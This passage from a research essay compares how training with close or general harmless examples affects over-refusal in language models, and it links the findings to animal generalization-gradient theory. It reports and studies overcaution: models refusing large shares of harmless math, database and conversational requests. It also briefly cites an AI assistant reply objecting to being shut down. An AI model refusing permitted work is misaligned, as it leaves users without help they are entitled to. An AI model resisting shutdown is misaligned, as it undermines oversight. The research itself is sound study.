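|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General conversation refused | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| OR-Bench hard subset refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, *SORRY-Bench* | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

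The close examples prevented far more over-refusal with about a ninetieth of the data. However, the trained model answered 8.0% of harmful requests on *SORRY-Bench*, when it would otherwise have answered 1.4%. This was still far below the 85.7% it answered before training.

The study overstates the benefit of the close examples. According to its text, they brought refusal below the level before training, but the published figures show this in only two of 20 comparisons (four combinations of model and training method, each with five harmless tests). Refusal ended equal to the original rate in two others and above it in the remaining 16.

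The 95.75% for math problems is also an extreme case. With general examples, the other three combinations refused 51%, 30% and none of the math problems. Lu and colleagues also drew 20,000 examples from Alpaca, and their models did not start refusing everything, so general examples will probably not usually fail this badly. Results were much more consistent on OR-Bench's hard subset, where all four combinations refused at least 98% of questions with general examples and 52% to 59% with close examples. General examples can keep a model answering math questions, but in these experiments they did almost nothing to prevent refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

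The two sets of examples differ in size and source as well as closeness, so Xue and colleagues also tested harmless examples made from the level 2 and level 3 rewrites. Refusal of general conversation rose from 21% with the closest examples to 55% with level 2 and 60% with level 3, about the same as with Alpaca. The share of harmful *SORRY-Bench* requests that the model answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with level 2 and 4.2% with level 3. Dropping one element from the harmless examples was evidently enough to lose most of their benefit.

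That is a much sharper decline than the one in refusal, which fell by only about 7 points between the sanitized prompts and level 2. One possible reason is that a sanitized prompt differs from its harmful original only in the harm, whereas a level 2 prompt may also lack a detail such as the filing cabinet, so the model can treat that detail as a reason to refuse.

Discrimination training in animals works on the same principle. Weisman and Palmer's pigeons learned where to stop responding only when similar rewarded trials were mixed in with the unrewarded ones. In refusal training, the response is the refusal, and the harmless examples correspond to the unrewarded stimulus. Spence's subtraction also predicts that an unrewarded stimulus weakens the response to a rewarded one more when the two are similar. Likewise, the close harmless examples weakened refusal of harmful requests more than Alpaca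 did. The analogy is imperfect, because Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons needed only silence as a contrast to develop a steep gradient around a tone, and silence does not closely resemble a tone.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with pairs in a larger experiment. They wanted Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. Training on about 40,000 political refusals alone raised refusal of the targeted requests from 9% to 85%. The effect also spread far beyond politics. Unsafe replies on three general tests of harm fell from 26% to 0.1%, and refusal of XSTest's safe questions rose from 2% to 74%.

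The researchers then wrote pairs of prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless prompt on the same political topic. They added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data of a comparable model, which had the following effect on new pairs.

| | Without the harmless prompts | With them | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless requests | 32.9% | 4.2% | 2.4 |
| Refusal of their harmful counterparts | 91.9% | 87.7% | 0.5 |

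Training on the harmless requests changed the model's behavior on the harmful ones only about a fifth as much as on the harmless ones, even though the two requests in each pair shared a topic. The model must have been using something besides the topic to tell them apart. However, the new pairs came from the same kind of generator as the training pairs, and the experiment covers one subject and mostly one model, so the model may distinguish the two less well on questions that people write themselves.

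The replies in harmless examples matter, as well as the examples' closeness. López-Ávila and colleagues also used 5,000 examples from an existing safety dataset, chosen without regard to politics. When they replaced the replies in that dataset with Qwen's own, refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one version of the training and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. Unsafe replies to harmful requests rose modestly. The prompts were almost identical, so the improvement came from the new replies or from the check that each one was an answer. Part of the damage that Xue and colleagues attribute to distant examples could therefore come from replies unlike the model's own.

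The harmless examples also don't always have to match particular harmful prompts. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) presents a method that reduces over-refusal by adjusting a model's hidden states. After calibration on 25 prompts from XSTest, the model answered 73.1% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 73.9% after calibration on 25 prompts from OR-Bench itself. Using 10 harmless lookalike prompts instead of 50 lowered the average share of harmless prompts answered across five tests by less than one percentage point. Once a model already refuses harmful requests, a few harmless prompts that sound dangerous may be enough to reduce over-refusal on many others.

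## Whether the psychological account fits language models

The claim that a generalization gradient describes suppression in language models rests on four premises:

1. Researchers can order inputs by their distance from the training examples without looking at how the model answers them.
2. Suppression falls steadily as this distance grows.
3. The curve has a stable shape, which predicts results for inputs nobody has tried.
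4. Whatever reshapes gradients in animals also reshapes them in models.

If the first three hold, the gradient is a good description. Borrowing psychology's explanations as well requires the fourth.

### Ordering inputs by distance

Some measures of distance clearly don't depend on the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues ranked Wikipedia articles with a separate search system, and people agreed with the ranking over broad bands. Other measures ignore meaning altogether. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compare two questions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

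$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

They first replace names and dates with placeholders, so "When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" have a similarity of 1.

No single scale fits all the results, however. A scale based on meaning cannot explain the Hindi example from Skow and colleagues, in which unlearning an answer in one script barely affected it in the other. A scale based on spelling also fails, because refusal training in 44 languages spread almost fully to Georgian, which has its own alphabet and no close relative among those languages. That result counts against the argument in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) that models work on sequences of tokens and so should be expected to generalize only to similar sequences, not to similar meanings.

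A defender of the gradient can reply that distance has more than one dimension:

$$d = a\,d_{\text{form}} + b\,d_{\text{content}}$$

In ideal suppression, a would be zero and b would be large. In practice, a seems to be large when a model unlearns a fact in one script and small after refusal training in many languages. Psychologists need such weights too. When Lee and Livesey directed people's attention to the color of circles, participants' choices hardly varied with the circles' size, and vice versa. A researcher who can pick any weights can fit almost any result, so researchers have to estimate the weights on one set of prompts and run the test on another.

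The weights on different kinds of similarity may also change with the size of the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which pretraining texts most affected a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts all shared short strings of tokens with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few tokens with the conversation but resembled it more abstractly. The study did not involve suppression, but it gives a reason to doubt that a distance measure developed on the small models used in most unlearning experiments will work on much larger ones.

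### Whether suppression falls steadily

The best support for a steady decline comes from Rinberg and colleagues, who found that accuracy recovered with distance under nearly all of their eight unlearning methods. Their curves have small bumps, but these occur at the same distances for every method, so they probably come from the questions rather than the unlearning.

Chang and Lee found that unlearning did more damage to questions with the same sentence pattern than to questions about related people. They made models unlearn facts about well-known people, such as Rowling's date of birth, and tested three kinds of other facts. Some concerned people in the same profession, such as the river where Mark Twain piloted steamboats. Others concerned people linked to the target, such as Emma Watson's first lead role. The rest concerned unrelated people but used the same sentence pattern as a question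 about an unlearned fact, such as when Mandela was born. Performance fell most on this third kind, and it fell further when a question shared both the sentence pattern and the profession or personal link.

Sentence form also affects how suppressed facts come back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on harmless data and checked whether it would give the authors' full names again. One dataset contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, a question that includes the unlearned name. The other contained questions asking for different authors' full names, in the same sentence pattern as the forget questions. The second dataset consistently restored more of the forgotten names. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient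 ascent, the first dataset restored no names, while the second restored names after only a few updates. Unlearning had apparently suppressed a way of answering as well as facts about particular authors.

An earlier benchmark study concluded that related subject matter drives this kind of recovery. Yoon and colleagues point out that its datasets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. Once they gave every dataset the same number of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. Meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored forgotten Harry Potter trivia about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

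None of this refutes the second premise if sentence form is another dimension of distance. A question that resembles the forget set in both form and subject is then closer to it overall, and the model's answers to it are damaged more. But form matters far more under some methods than others. In tests by Peleg and colleagues, GradDiff badly damaged answers to questions that shared only a sentence pattern with the forget set, while RMU hardly affected them.

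Suppression sometimes increases with distance, as it did when Peleg and colleagues' Llama model unlearned four subjects with GradDiff, probably because the retain questions covered only the nearer tiers. Spence's theory can explain this because it makes responding depend on distance from both kinds of training example, whereas a curve drawn against distance from the forget set alone cannot. The steady decline therefore describes averages over many related subjects fairly well, but it poorly predicts suppression on any particular question.

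### Whether the curve has a stable shape

Rinberg and colleagues tested one method, ELM, on four models and found nearly identical curves. Studies of how forgetting spreads between languages also provide some evidence of stability. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* repeated its main experiment with two more unlearning methods. The amount of forgetting varied, but forgetting again tended to spread further between languages that share a family or script. *Multilingual Amnesia* likewise reports that the direction and size of the spread between languages did not depend on the method. Skow and colleagues' results are less consistent, since RMU leaked most often in Russian and SimNPO had no typical worst language.

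The ELM result also counts against a universal law, because the other methods produced different curves on the same model. Marjieh and colleagues describe Shepard's law as applying to all intelligent entities and all stimuli. A curve that changes with the unlearning method is much less general. It may not even stay the same for a given method across models, since PDU lowered accuracy on the most distant subjects by less than one point in Llama but by about 16 points in Ministral.

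The shape can also depend on a network's basic arithmetic. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, analyzed attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In a simplified form called linear attention, the response to a new cue rises in a straight line with its cosine similarity ρ to a stored one. In softmax attention, the standard form, it rises in proportion to $e^{\rho/\tau}$ until it nears its ceiling, where τ sets how selective the attention is. For two vectors of length 1 at a distance d, ρ equals 1 − d²/2, so

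$$e^{\rho/\tau} = e^{1/\tau}\,e^{-d^2/(2\tau)}$$

This is a bell curve in d, not Shepard's exponential. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compare stimuli. The network's performance closely matched their theory for similarity that declines linearly with distance.

These results may not contradict Shepard's law, because the law describes generalization from a single example, with distance measured in the learner's own psychological space. Suppression training uses many examples and usually a retain set, and nobody has mapped that space for a suppressed model. Even without a universal law, if a method's curve carries over between models, developers could measure it once on a cheap model and use it to plan for an expensive one. The curve probably would not predict individual cases well, since even after measuring gradients directly,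 Chen and colleagues could predict only weakly which harmless lookalikes would change the most.

### Whether training reshapes the curve as it does in animals

Models, like animals, learn a sharper boundary when trained on contrasting examples that lie close to it. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones prevented far more over-refusal than general harmless examples did. In López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment, such close examples reduced refusals of harmless political prompts much more than refusals of their harmful counterparts.

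Varied training examples seem to help too, as they did for the dogs that learned ten herb mixtures. Yoon and colleagues rephrased the forget questions in varied sentence patterns before unlearning. The model forgot faster and lost less of its general ability, and harmless fine-tuning brought back fewer of the facts. Peleg and colleagues trained models on their own varied data, then tried to extract the facts with role-play and with questions in French and Spanish. Training had included none of these, but they raised the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points.

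A skeptic can answer that almost any theory of learning predicts these results. A spam filter also draws a better boundary when its training includes messages from both sides of it, and explaining why doesn't require pigeon experiments. The pattern also has exceptions. Even after RMU training on Peleg and colleagues' contrasts, reverse questions still elicited nearly every fact.

More specifically, Spence's theory predicts that a close contrast should also weaken the response to the trained stimulus itself. As predicted, Xue and colleagues' model answered more harmful requests after training with close harmless examples than with general ones. But an ordinary trade-off between safety and helpfulness would have the same effect. The effects of contrast and variety therefore support the fourth premise only weakly. Effects that other theories don't predict, such as peak shift, would be much better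 evidence.

### A slope or a step

A rival view is that the model has learned a category, such as "harmful requests" or "questions about the Challenger disaster", and applies a rule to it. If so, suppression should be equally strong for every prompt in the category, however little the prompt resembles the training examples, and absent for prompts outside it.

In Peleg and colleagues' older data, JensUn's effect appears to drop off abruptly, because the model lost every answer about the shuttle but very little in the more distant tiers. The retain training may explain the small losses in tiers 1 to 5, which it covered, but accuracy also held up well on tiers 6 to 15, which it did not cover.

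Other research on language models supports both rule-based and similarity-based generalization. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) compared a rule-based model and an analogical one as explanations of how GPT-J, an early open model, forms nouns from adjectives. Both explained regular patterns equally well, but the overall results suggested a larger role for analogy than researchers had assumed. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) gave pretrained models examples in the prompt. A model with 70 billion parameters generalized partly by rule, while one with 1 billion relied on similarity to the examples. If fine-tuning works the same way, suppression in larger models should more often stop at a sharp boundary and less often fade gradually as inputs become less similar. The paper did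 not test this prediction, which may not hold because fine-tuning stores information in weights rather than in context.

A sudden drop in refusals does not prove that the model uses a rule. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at 6 and fall by 1 with each unit of distance.

| Distance | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of refusal | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Chance of refusal | 99.8% | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |

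The log-odds fall at a constant rate, but three quarters of the drop in refusals occurs in the middle third of the scale. Jordan's finding that models treat most prompts consistently therefore fits either a slope or a step. A smooth average doesn't prove a slope, because many separate steps can also average out to a smooth curve.

The two views are also more similar than they seem. In Shepard's derivation, every possible region has a sharp edge, and the slope comes from the learner's uncertainty about where that edge lies. As examples on both sides of the edge reduce this uncertainty, an ideal learner's slope should steepen toward a step.

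To tell the views apart, researchers need to vary category and distance independently. They could write harmful and harmless prompts at several matched distances from the training examples and compare the log-odds of refusal, which will depend only on category if the model uses a rule and only on distance if it uses similarity. López-Ávila and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and found that category clearly mattered. The remaining test is to vary the distance among harmful requests alone. Researchers could also train a second model on examples from a different part of the same category and check whether the refusal curve moves with the examples, as it should if the model uses similarity, or keeps its edge in the same place, as it should if the model uses a rule.

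### Predictions that remain untested

No published experiment appears to have tested peak shift, renewal or Shepard's law in the fine-tuned weights of a language model. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) comes close by applying Shepard's exponential to language models, but it builds the curve into the rule for scoring their choices, so it can't show whether the models follow the curve.

Qiao came closest to testing renewal. After training small attention networks on general association tasks, Qiao gave them a sequence in which a cue appeared with an outcome next to one context token, and then without the outcome next to another. Qiao then tested the cue with the first context token again. Softmax networks showed renewal of 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two, beyond what adding the separate effects of cue and context could explain. Networks that store everything in a single memory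 and correct it by prediction error, much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does, showed no extra renewal in 18 of 21 cases.

The difference arises because softmax attention keeps every earlier token, so the original pairing remains available, but only for as long as the prompt lasts. Fine-tuning changes weights, which keep no separate record of each example. In this respect, fine-tuning is more like the networks that showed no extra renewal. A large model could still learn to suppress an answer only in certain contexts, so the question is open.

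Researchers could test renewal by teaching a model invented facts in one format, unlearning them in a second, and then asking for them in the first format and in a third. If the first and third formats are equally distant from the second, only renewal predicts that the model will recall more of the facts in the first. Summation and retardation tests of a refused phrase or a forgotten fact would be just as easy.

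### An experiment on peak shift in refusal

Harmful requests make a poor scale for testing peak shift because the more explicit ones are also more harmful, and most models already refuse them more often. An arbitrary policy would avoid this problem. A researcher could invent 21 towns, put them in a random order and write delivery reports for the model to summarize. Each report would mention five consecutive towns from that order, with the middle one appearing three times, the two beside it twice each, and the outer two once each.

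The overlap between two reports is the product of their mention counts for each town, added up over all towns. It is 19 when the reports have the same central town and falls to 16, 10, 4, 1 and 0 as the centers move from one to five towns apart. The overlap therefore sets the distance between reports before any training.

The main group of models would learn to refuse reports centered on town 11 and to summarize those centered on town 12, mixed with ordinary prompts and helpful replies. The experiment also needs several controls:

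- One group would train without the town 12 reports.
- Another would have reports centered on town 16 in their place, which don't overlap with the refused ones.
- A mirror-image group would summarize reports centered on town 10, which should move any peak the other way.
- Each training run would use a new random order of towns, so that no accident of naming could produce the result.

The test would use new reports centered on each town from 3 to 19 and measure how much the log-odds of refusal rose over the untrained model. Training should stop at the same moderate level in every group, such as 75% refusal for town 11, because refusal rates near 100% across many towns would hide a peak. When Joad and colleagues added refusal directions to a model's hidden states, they similarly found that refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts differed most at intermediate strengths, and that the difference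 shrank as the strength increased further.

The learning-dynamics equation gives exact predictions if we substitute the overlap between reports for the kernel. Suppose training raises the log-odds of refusal by 4 for town 11 and leaves them unchanged for town 12. Keeping town 12 unchanged takes 16/19, or 0.84, units of push away from refusal there for each unit of push toward refusal at town 11. Before scaling, the effect is 19 − 0.84 × 16 = 5.5 at town 11 and 16 − 0.84 × 10 = 7.6 at town 10. The equation therefore predicts that the model will refuse most strongly at town 10, where it was never trained to refuse.

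| Central town | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (refused) | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, with town 12 summarized | 0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Similarity, without the town 12 reports | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Rule: refuse if town 9 appears | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Rule: refuse everything before town 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

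The reports would also share much ordinary wording, which adds the same amount to every overlap. That would raise the far end of the curve, but the peak would still be displaced.

A model can follow the last rule only if it knows the order of the towns. A second version of the experiment could therefore use numbered districts. Lee and Livesey note that people tend to show peak shift when the relation between stimuli is hard to spot, for example because the stimuli are complex or people have to respond quickly. If models resemble people, the named towns should produce a peak and the numbered districts a plateau.

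A plateau could also come from similarity, if generalization is so broad that the peak lies beyond the tested range. Lee and Livesey used typicality ratings to address this. For a model, the distance between hidden states, measured before training, could serve the same purpose. If refusal stays high for district 3 even though its reports are far from the training reports by this measure, a rule is the better explanation.

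Refusal counts as peak shift only if it rises from town 11 to a peak and then falls toward town 3. The researcher should locate the peak in half of the training runs and test for the rise and fall in the other half. The pattern also has to appear within single runs, because averaging runs that follow a rule with runs that follow similarity could produce a peak that no model has.

If the gradients of the reports overlap as planned but the peak stays at town 11, the most distinctive prediction of the analogy with animals will have failed. If the peak moves, the result will matter to developers, because harmless examples on one side of a refused request could make over-refusal worse on the other. At town 10, for example, the predicted rise is 5.5 with the town 12 reports and 3.4 without them.
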